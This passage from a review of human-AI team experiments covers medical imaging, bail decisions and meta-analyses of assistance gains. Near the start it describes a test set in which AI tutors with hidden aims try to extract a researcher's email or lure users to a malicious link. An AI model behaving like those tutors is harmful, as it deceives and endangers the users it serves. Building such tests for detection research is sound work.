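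The method could not have worked for deception, because the AI's confidence scores there contained no information about which answers were wrong, and adjusting the scores could not add it. In pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the AI was more confident in the correct one about 81% of the time across all domains together. On deception, the figure was about 50%, the same as chance.

Dividing the work between people and the AI nevertheless had more potential for deception than for most other domains. In conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people caught cases the AI missed, such as attempts to obtain a researcher's email address, and the AI caught suspicious links that people had mistaken for educational resources. Assigning conversations by type of threat might therefore work where assigning them by confidence does not, but the researchers noticed this pattern afterwards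 and did not test the idea on new conversations.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each uncertain question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini wrote the smaller questions and answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model then combined the answers. The results varied widely by task. Compared with the majority answer of people working alone, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on factual search and from 37.5% to 62.5% on long texts, but fell from 50% to 8.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Because the AI made the final decision, this was not AI assistance in the usual sense.

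The method got every question wrong on the deception task. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People can often do a factual search by looking up one fact at a time, but they may have to consider the whole conversation to notice deception.

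### Changing only what counts as correct

All these comparisons either leave the source of the ground truth the same or change something else along with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on nutrition that came closer to changing only the source. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals along with explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the real task, some participants decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. In a simpler substitute, called a proxy task, others saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The photographs stayed the same, but the correct answer changed from a fact about the meal to the AI's output.

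One kind of explanation showed four similar meals with known fat content, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. People doing the substitute task, predicting the AI's decisions, preferred and trusted the similar meals more. People doing the real task, judging the fat content, preferred and trusted the ingredient list more, even though they were better at recognising the AI's errors when they saw similar meals.

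Buçinca and colleagues argue that a substitute task forces people to pay attention to the AI, whereas people making a real decision can ignore it. Their argument is a reason for caution about any experiment that replaces a difficult decision with a convenient one. But their study does not test the difference between discovery and emulation, because human judgement did not define the correct answer in either version of the task. The instructions and information given to participants also changed along with the ground truth.

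None of these studies changes only the source of the ground truth. An experiment could do so by reusing the hotel reviews. Half the participants would judge whether the writer had stayed at the hotel, and the researcher would score their answers against records of who wrote each review. The other half would judge whether the same review sounds genuine, and the researcher would score their answers against the majority vote of a large panel of readers. The first question is a discovery task and the second is an emulation task, but both use the same texts and have the same two possible answers. Each task would need its own AI, trained on that task's labels, but the type of model and the display would be the same for both.

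The researcher would then show predictions to a random half of the participants in each task and compare the assistance gains between tasks. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two gains would take about 2,600 judgements from each of the four groups, or 20 each from about 130 people. This assumes that people are right about 70% of the time and that their errors are independent, so a real experiment would probably need more. Adding groups that also see highlighted words would test the claim about generalisation by showing whether the highlights help in one task but not the other.

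The performance gap between people and the AI would still be a problem, because people probably find it easier to judge what sounds genuine than what is genuine. The researcher could choose reviews on which people alone score, say, 60% and the AI 80% in both tasks. The researcher would have to use one group's scores to choose the reviews and take the results from another group, because some reviews would look easy or hard in the first group only by chance. If people still gained more from assistance in the discovery task, the performance gap could not be the reason.

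Matching the tasks in this way would make the emulation task less like sorting ordinary documents. Readers mostly agree about what sounds genuine when a review is clear, so a task on which people score only 60% would consist mainly of ambiguous reviews. The researcher would therefore also need a version with randomly selected reviews. If people gained more from AI assistance in the discovery task only when compared with this version, that would mean they gain more because the AI is further ahead of them in discovery tasks, not because an outside process determines the answer.

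## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Most participants in the experiments described so far were online workers with little at stake. Professionals such as radiologists and judges have years of training, often have information that the AI lacks, and are accountable for their mistakes. These differences could make them better at using AI assistance, or less willing to accept it.

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, an AI flags possible abnormalities in images, and researchers have run randomised trials.

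### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but radiologists still miss some cancers that they could have recognised. In retrospective studies, 20–30% of cancers diagnosed between screenings had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram, according to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Many countries also have too few breast radiologists.

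The article describes a Swedish trial that tested whether AI could help with both problems. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read the images. With AI, the procedure had several steps:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
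3. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists looked at the images without the marks first and then with them.
4. The researchers told radiologists to call back women in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The table also gives the number of cancers found at screening, taken from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

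| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers without causing more false alarms. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists also made 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

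Biopsies or surgical samples confirmed the cancers that radiologists found at screening. Women whom radiologists cleared had no biopsy, so the researchers followed them for up to two years to see who developed cancer before the next screening. This follow-up largely solves the problem of selective labels, because a missed cancer that causes symptoms will eventually enter the records. A missed cancer that grows slowly may not, but randomisation should make slow-growing cancers equally common in both groups.

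### What the difference between screenings shows

Cancers diagnosed between screenings tend to have a worse prognosis, so the researchers chose them as the trial's main outcome. Roughly 82 women had such a cancer with AI, compared with 93 without it, a reduction of 12%. With so few cases, the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI was acceptably safe, which they defined as at most a 20% increase in these cancers. The result meets that standard, since even the upper estimate is an 18% increase. It does not show that AI reduces the number of cancers missed until symptoms appear.

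The higher share of cancers found at screening is also less direct evidence of this than it seems. The share is the number found at screening divided by all the cancers found by the end of follow-up:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

If the AI group had had as many cancers between screenings as the other group, screening would still have found 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4% of its cancers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and a small part from having fewer between screenings.

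Doctors found about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the other, although two large random groups should contain about the same number. Radiologists might have found some of the additional cancers at the next screening anyway, in which case AI allowed earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would do more harm than good. Longer follow-up could help distinguish these possibilities, because cancers that AI only found earlier should later appear in the other group too.

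### A change in workflow as well as assistance

Most women in the trial's AI group had one radiologist instead of two, so the results combine the benefit of the scores and marks with any harm from losing the second reader. They are therefore not a strict measure of assistance gain. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it could not test for complementary performance.

Two other studies in the review fill some of these gaps. A Swedish study found that one radiologist plus an AI detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (1.04 times as many), as did the AI alone (0.98 times as many). In South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. The Korean comparison is closer to pure assistance, although it was not a randomised trial.

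Two features of mammography may explain this success. The AI in the randomised trial trained partly on earlier mammograms in which radiologists had missed a visible cancer, so it could learn more than radiologists' opinions. Radiologists can also look again at an area the AI marks, which makes its output easier to check than a prediction about a defendant.

### Chest X-rays and unused information

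*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result from an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment that divided statements between people and an AI.

All the radiologists saw the X-rays. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Most radiologists read different patients' X-rays under each condition, while others read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI.

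The researchers measured accuracy by how well assessments separated patients with a condition from those without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction would have scored 0.88, so complementary performance was possible.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average error by 4%.

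To explain this, the researchers modelled how radiologists combine their own view with the AI's:

new odds = Lᵇ × (own odds)ᵈ

L is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. The exponent b is the weight on the AI's evidence, and d is the weight on the radiologist's own. An ideal decision maker would set both exponents to 1 and adjust L for any evidence the AI and the radiologist shared. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and L was calculated as if the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's. So radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall and also showed a form of correlation neglect.

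For example, suppose that 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist estimates a 10% chance for one patient, and the AI estimates 40%. The AI's odds are 0.4/0.6 and the odds for an average patient are 0.2/0.8, so L is about 2.67. The radiologist's new odds are:

2.67^0.26 × (0.1/0.9)^0.88 ≈ 0.19

This corresponds to a probability of about 16%. The radiologist is now more worried, though the AI's estimate may only reflect a faint shadow that the radiologist had already examined and dismissed. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it did raise radiologists' estimates on average, whereas an ideal decision maker would have lowered them.

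Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They acknowledge that this might change if radiologists were trained to better combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment. They tested an image classifier from 2019 and leave open whether the conclusion applies to generative AI.

The ground truth was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. This avoids selective labels, because the experts could assess every patient, including those who never had further tests. But the AI could get no credit for noticing a disease that the experts missed. The experts had also read the clinical histories, so the history may have helped participants partly by giving them the same information as the people who set the answers. The main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer,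 but all of them also relied on radiologists' opinions.

### Prostate scans and rejected advice

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Tan's research group asked eight radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to decide from prostate scans whether each patient had clinically significant cancer. The scans had biopsy results, so the group did not need labels made by experts. In the first study, the radiologists judged 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer.

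The radiologists were right 63.2% of the time alone and 66.2% with AI, while the AI alone was right 69.3% of the time. Assistance therefore closed about half of the gap between the radiologists and the AI, but there was no complementary performance, since the AI alone was still more accurate. These results resemble those of the crowdworkers on fake hotel reviews, although all the participants here were practising radiologists.

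The gain was small because the eight radiologists usually kept their own answer when they disagreed with the AI. They made 600 judgements and initially disagreed with the AI on 181 of them. They switched to the AI's answer 37 times, and 29 of those switches were right. In the other 144 cases, they kept their own answer and were right 64 times. Following the AI in every disagreement would have produced 109 correct answers instead of 93.

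At least a month later, the researchers showed each radiologist their accuracy alone, their accuracy with AI, and the AI's own accuracy. The radiologists then judged 100 cases, this time seeing the AI's prediction from the start. They were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the AI. On the 50 cases that appeared in both studies, their accuracy with AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, which was not a significant change.

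The feedback does not seem to have convinced them that the AI was better. They rated its accuracy at an average of 2.4 out of 5 after the first study and 2.1 after the second. Some of their complaints were specific, such as its poor performance in one part of the prostate, so they may have had reasons for doubt that overall accuracy did not address. But when they overruled the AI in the second study, they were right only 35% of the time.

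Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about groups of radiologists using AI. In the first study, the majority vote of the eight radiologists with AI was right in 73.3% of cases, significantly better than the AI by their test. However, the difference was only three patients, and in the second study the vote was slightly less accurate than the AI. It would also be impractical for most hospitals to have eight radiologists read every scan.

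A much larger study suggests that the basic pattern holds beyond these eight people. Consultant360's *Multinational Study* summarises an experiment with 61 radiologists from 17 countries. With AI, they detected 96.8% of significant prostate cancers, compared with 94.3% without it, and correctly cleared 50.1% of patients who had no significant cancer, compared with 46.7%. The AI alone again did better than the radiologists did with its help.

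### What students learned from an AI

An AI could also help people by teaching them to do a task better themselves. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 336 second-year medical students in China, who had almost no experience diagnosing lung cancer from scans.

All the students attended a lecture and then a 25-minute workshop with the same teacher. For half of them, the workshop included scans on which an AI had outlined possible tumours, measured them and estimated the chance of cancer. Everyone then judged 30 new scans, half with the AI's help and half without it. Tissue samples had confirmed the 15 cancers, and three years of follow-up had shown that the other 15 growths were harmless.

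| Help from AI | Overall accuracy | Cancers detected | Harmless growths recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.8% | 56.8% |
| In training only | 71.0% | 74.7% | 67.4% |
| In the test only | 75.5% | 70.6% | 80.4% |
| In both | 81.3% | 83.2% | 79.4% |

Students who had trained with the AI were more accurate even when they judged the scans alone. They had therefore learned something they could apply to new patients, as people did from written hypotheses about fake reviews. The improvement was only about 3 percentage points, and the experiment did not test whether it lasted. It is also unclear whether the annotations taught them a pattern that the AI had found or simply where to look.

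Students who had the AI's help only in training or only in the test recognised more harmless growths but missed more cancers. Accuracy alone would not show this problem. If a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, their decisions may have become worse overall. Only the students who had help in both stages got better at recognising both harmless growths and cancers.

Training also changed how students used the AI's advice during the test. Students with AI training rejected 15.5% of its correct predictions, compared with 22.8% for those without it. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of its wrong predictions, so the training did more than make students trust the AI. Even so, the AI alone was right about 85% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

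### Judges who override risk scores

Bail decisions are harder to check than medical diagnoses because researchers cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods for estimating the accuracy of these decisions despite this problem. They used records from one US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Judges there saw each defendant's risk score and a recommendation, which they could override.

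Methods of this kind generally use differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, so two judges receive similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60 of every 100, and 12 of those released commit a crime or miss court. The lenient judge releases 90, and 24 of them do so. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, then 12 of the 30 additional people released commit a crime or miss court, a rate of 40%. The lenient judge's records therefore show roughly what would have happened if the strict judge had released more people.

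This gives no information about the ten defendants whom both judges would detain, so researchers have to extrapolate from the others. The calculation also fails if the judges disagree about who is dangerous, because the lenient judge may then detain some people whom the strict one would release.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so at least some people can improve on a risk score in a discovery task with little verifiability.

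Judges may have overridden the algorithm in some cases to serve aims that these measures do not capture. For example, a judge may accept a slightly higher risk of a missed court date so that a defendant can keep a job. But such aims would not easily explain why one group of judges did better than the algorithm on both measures.

The findings about these judges may not apply to other public services. In child welfare, caseworkers who override risk scores may reduce racial disparities and improve accuracy.

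### Private information, training and responsibility

The most obvious reason to keep professionals involved is that they have information the AI lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, clinical histories improved the radiologists' estimates, but radiologists lost this benefit when they combined their own information badly with the AI's predictions. Judges also see and hear things that a risk score leaves out, yet most of their overrides did not improve on the score. What they notice in court may be a poor guide to what a defendant will do, or they may give it too much weight.

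Training reduces how much people can gain from AI. In the study of 61 radiologists, non-experts benefited more than experts. Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1*, found the same pattern among two experienced and two less experienced doctors who read scans from 646 men. A wider performance gap between the AI and the less expert readers would explain both results. The doctors in the prostate study rarely abandoned a correct judgement to follow a wrong one from the AI, so most of their changes of mind were improvements.

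However, Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither a radiologist's experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted how much AI helped them. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically benefited more. This may be because people can only know when to accept advice if they know when they are likely to be wrong.

Responsibility for a decision could encourage people to check advice carefully, but it can also encourage them to protect themselves from blame. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges may expect less blame for a mistake when an algorithm has recommended the same decision. If so,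 a recommendation can change a decision even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

Public pressure can also lead judges to release fewer defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct rates barely changed, so the judges followed the algorithm more without using it more effectively.

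In the chest X-ray experiment, offering some radiologists a chance to earn $120 for accurate estimates did not significantly change the effects of AI or clinical history. Low pay is therefore unlikely to be the main reason why people in other experiments combined AI predictions poorly with their own judgement. However, a bonus is a weak substitute for the threat of a lawsuit or a patient's death, and none of the radiologists in the experiment were treating the patients whose X-rays they read.

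### Agreement as a measure of clinical benefit

Researchers often judge whether doctors use AI well by checking when the doctors accept or reject its advice. The position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a poor measure of clinical benefit. It extends the criticism to measures of trust and to doctors' accuracy on the particular task that the AI performs.

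One reason is that doctors can use part of a recommendation. A doctor might follow an AI's suggestion to give a drug but choose a different dose, which an experiment that offers only "accept" or "reject" cannot record. Wrong advice can also be useful, as when an incorrect diagnosis prompts a doctor to order a test that reveals the real problem. If the experiment ended with the diagnosis, researchers would see only the mistake.

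Doctors may also use AI differently in a hospital than in an experiment. Doctors who consider a prediction carefully during a study might never use it at work if it appears only after they have ordered treatment. They might also find a use that the AI's developers did not expect, such as showing an explanation to a patient. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore want researchers to test AI within doctors' wider work. For example, radiologists could write a diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient.

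These criticisms apply to several of the experiments above. The prostate study measured a yes-or-no diagnosis, whereas a radiologist writing a report might also recommend another scan or state how urgently the patient needs a biopsy. The chest X-ray experiment was somewhat more realistic because it recorded probabilities and decisions about further treatment, but it did not track patients' outcomes.

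Accuracy on the AI's task still matters when it largely determines what happens next. If radiologists wrongly clear a man with significant prostate cancer, an unusually detailed report may not help him. Sivaraman and colleagues accept that measures of reliance can be appropriate if the experiment resembles the actual work. Their argument is strongest where an AI's prediction is only a small part of a decision.

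The Swedish mammography trial comes closest to what they recommend, because it changed how a working screening programme operated and then counted cancers. It did not need to record whether radiologists agreed with the AI, since radiologists who dismissed its marks and those who never needed its help both contributed to the result through the cancers they found or missed.

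## What meta-analyses show

An experiment on AI assistance usually tests one AI with one group of participants on a few tasks at most, so its result may not hold elsewhere. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. It can also test for moderators, features of the experiments that are associated with larger or smaller effects. If the source of the ground truth matters as much as Lai and colleagues suggested, it should be a moderator in a meta-analysis that recorded it.

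### How researchers pool experiments

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers or the error in a house price estimate. Meta-analysts convert the results to a common scale, often Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants' scores vary. It includes a small correction because this ratio tends to be too large in small samples. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

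Suppose again that people judge 60% of defendants correctly alone and 65% with help from an AI that is right 68% of the time. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, then, ignoring the correction:

g over people alone = (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5

g against the better of the two = (65 − 68) / 10 = −0.3

When the AI is more accurate than people, the second comparison is stricter, because someone who copied every AI prediction would score 0 on it. A positive value on this comparison means complementary performance. When people are more accurate than the AI, the two comparisons are the same.

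The meta-analyst then averages the values of g, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Most of the recent meta-analyses use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between experiments. The model can account for related results, such as those from several groups in one experiment that share a control group.

Hedges' g can make gains on easy emulation tasks look large compared with gains on discovery tasks, because scores often bunch together when nearly everyone does well, which makes the standard deviation small. Suppose AI assistance raises office workers' accuracy at sorting documents from 96% to 98%, and the standard deviation is 2 points. The g for this gain is 1, twice as large as for the 5-point gain on defendants.

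### Gains over people, losses against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the most widely used meta-analysis of human-AI teams, combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes only experiments that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were not generative.

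*AutoAnalysis*, from the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and an almost entirely different set of experiments. Its October 2026 results include 1,955 comparisons with people alone but only 171 of the stricter comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI by itself. The table shows the average g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues | *AutoAnalysis* |
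|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of people and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average human-AI teams did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This was still true with much more capable AI.

The estimated gain over people alone may be somewhat too high. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish small experiments mainly if they succeed. Neither meta-analysis found clear evidence of this problem in the stricter comparison.

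Results also varied widely around the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in the stricter comparison came from something other than sampling error. Some of it came from the type of task. When teams had to choose an answer or give a number, they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.27). When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes it was not significantly above zero.

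This division does not match the one between discovery and emulation. Decision tasks include both discovery tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested, and emulation tasks, such as deciding whether a document is about sport.

### Who is better alone

The strongest moderator was whether people or the AI did better alone. The table shows the results from Vaccaro and colleagues.

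| Better alone | Effect sizes | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

AI assistance helped people more when the AI was better than they were at the task, but the human-AI team still did worse than the AI alone. When people were better than the AI, they gained less from its help, but the team usually outperformed either one working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another possibility is that people mostly stick to their own judgement, which works well only if they are usually right.

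Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%.

Detecting fake reviews is a discovery task, while recognising birds is closer to emulation. The assistance gain was larger for the reviews (14 points compared with 9), as Lai and colleagues would predict, but only the team judging birds achieved complementary performance. However, the AI was 18 points ahead of people on the reviews and 8 points behind them on the birds. The experiment kept the AI's accuracy constant but not the gap between AI and human performance, so it cannot show whether the source of the ground truth made any difference.

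*AutoAnalysis* also reports larger gains over people alone when the AI was better. Teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants, whereas one would expect them to gain more if assistance mainly corrected their inattention. The crowdworker comparison is only indirect evidence about emulation tasks, because it pools tasks of every kind. The researchers tested many moderators one at a time, so an apparent effect of one may come from another.

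### Checking a meta-analysis run by AI

AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*. They searched for papers, decided which to include, extracted the numbers and calculated the averages.

Earlier language models were not reliable enough to extract data for meta-analyses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a 2025 test by Jansen and colleagues in which eight models took less than an hour in total to extract data that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Their accuracy ranged from high to low, depending on what they had to extract, and was consistently lower than that of human coders.

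The agents in *AutoAnalysis* use much newer models. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the abstracts, and GPT-6 Astra read the papers and extracted the results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, then had Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, check its own random samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The disagreements about full papers arose because it could not access the text.

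These checks are encouraging but small. Finding no mistakes in 30 papers is compatible with mistakes in up to about 10% of all the papers, even if the second model would have noticed every one. The researchers call their checks a "sanity check" and want larger, independent ones, including checks of how the agents coded the moderators. The main result is more secure than the moderator results because it matches the one people obtained by hand from earlier experiments. It also held after eight outlying experiments were removed, although the loss against the better of the human or AI alone shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

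### Explanations with and without feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly affect how well teams performed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that explanations had failed because participants could not learn how to use them. They reviewed the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback.

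Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session, without practice beforehand. The table compares teams that received explanations with the better of people alone and AI alone.

| Teams with explanations | Effect sizes | Average g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
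| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses. With feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero. Berger and colleagues estimated a 97% probability that feedback was associated with better results for teams that had explanations, but they found no such association for teams without them. One interpretation is that explanations become useful once people have seen which ones tend to accompany right answers.

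None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the experiments with feedback, such as their tasks, may account for the difference. Seven tasks had both feedback and explanations, and three of these came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where the AI was about as accurate as people and teams did well even without explanations. The result for feedback may therefore partly reflect a small performance gap. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the original moderators added in turn, and feedback was still associated with better results. But those moderators cover only whether people or the AI did better alone, not by how much.

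Only one of the seven tasks, predicting reoffending, involved forecasting an event. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) reports that in this experiment, seeing the AI's predictions tended to make people more accurate. There was no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further, even though participants received feedback. The evidence that feedback makes explanations useful is therefore especially weak for discovery tasks.

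If feedback makes explanations useful, a lack of feedback should matter most in discovery tasks such as bail decisions, where judges may never learn the outcome. In emulation tasks, people can often see for themselves whether the AI's label is correct.

Even with immediate feedback, people can be slow to learn that an AI is better than they are. Suppose that the judge in the example, who is right about 60% of defendants, and the AI, which is right about 68%, disagree about 30 of every 100 defendants, and that the AI is right about 19 of these and the judge about the other 11. Over 30 cases, a typical length for these experiments, they will disagree about nine defendants on average. In nine disagreements, the judge has about a one-in-five chance of being right more often than the AI, and could then reasonably conclude from the feedback that the AI was worse.

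Berger and colleagues similarly warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. In three experiments for which they had data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow a better AI only when they received informative signals about the task. In a bail experiment that reveals every outcome immediately, people may therefore use explanations better than judges could in court.

### Explanations in more and less careful experiments

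A more direct way to measure the value of explanations is to compare people who received them with people in the same experiment who saw only the AI's predictions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, did this for classification tasks, using 33 studies from 27 papers. People who saw predictions and explanations did better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who saw predictions alone (g = 0.09). If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the 0.09 advantage would be less than one point.

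Even this small advantage may partly reflect bias in the studies. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials, which covers, for example, whether researchers assigned participants to groups properly and whether they excluded people afterwards. The advantage of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

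The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The average was 0.11 for explanations that showed which inputs mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for explanations of what would have changed the prediction.

*AutoAnalysis*, by contrast, associates explanations with larger gains over people alone. The two results could both hold. Generative AI can write explanations that include facts and arguments as well as information about its own prediction, so they may be more useful than highlighted words. But *AutoAnalysis* compares experiments that had explanations with different experiments that did not, and these may differ in other ways. Haag's comparison within experiments is better evidence of what explanations contribute, at least for the mostly older systems it covers.

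### What participants could have known

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that most experiments cannot show that people use AI badly, because participants did not receive enough information to work out the best response. On this argument, a negative g against the better of people and AI is not enough to show it either. They examined 46 of the studies in Lai and colleagues' survey, 39 of which had tasks that researchers could score against a correct answer. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

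One example is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants lose 50 cents each time they book a delayed flight or reject a punctual one. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are delayed.

Suppose the AI correctly identifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, 80% of its warnings are right, and participants should follow them. But if only 10 of every 100 flights are delayed, the AI correctly warns about 8 of them and wrongly warns about 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Only 8 of its 26 warnings (31%) are then right, so participants should book those flights anyway. Someone who doesn't know how common delays are cannot tell whether to follow the warnings, however carefully they think.

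Hullman and colleagues also distinguish a bad decision from an unlucky one. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain isn't a mistake, even if the day turns out dry. Similarly, people who follow a wrong AI prediction may have had good grounds to expect it to be right, so overreliance doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

The objection does not undermine the measured gains. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, and those with it are more accurate, the AI caused the improvement. It is still uncertain why teams fall short of the AI. People may use their information badly, or they may never have learned that the AI was better.

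The objection probably applies more strongly to discovery tasks. People who predict violent rearrest need to know how rare it is, whereas people who sort documents already know what makes an answer correct and need less information from the experimenter. If experimenters leave out such information in discovery tasks, they may mistake the effect of poor instructions for poor human judgement. Feedback can supply what is missing, but Hullman and colleagues point out that participants need many cases because each one teaches them little.

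### Adding the source of the ground truth

None of these meta-analyses reports results by the source of the ground truth. Vaccaro and colleagues coded features such as the type of data, AI and participant, and Berger and colleagues added features related to learning. Haag compared results only by risk of bias and type of explanation.

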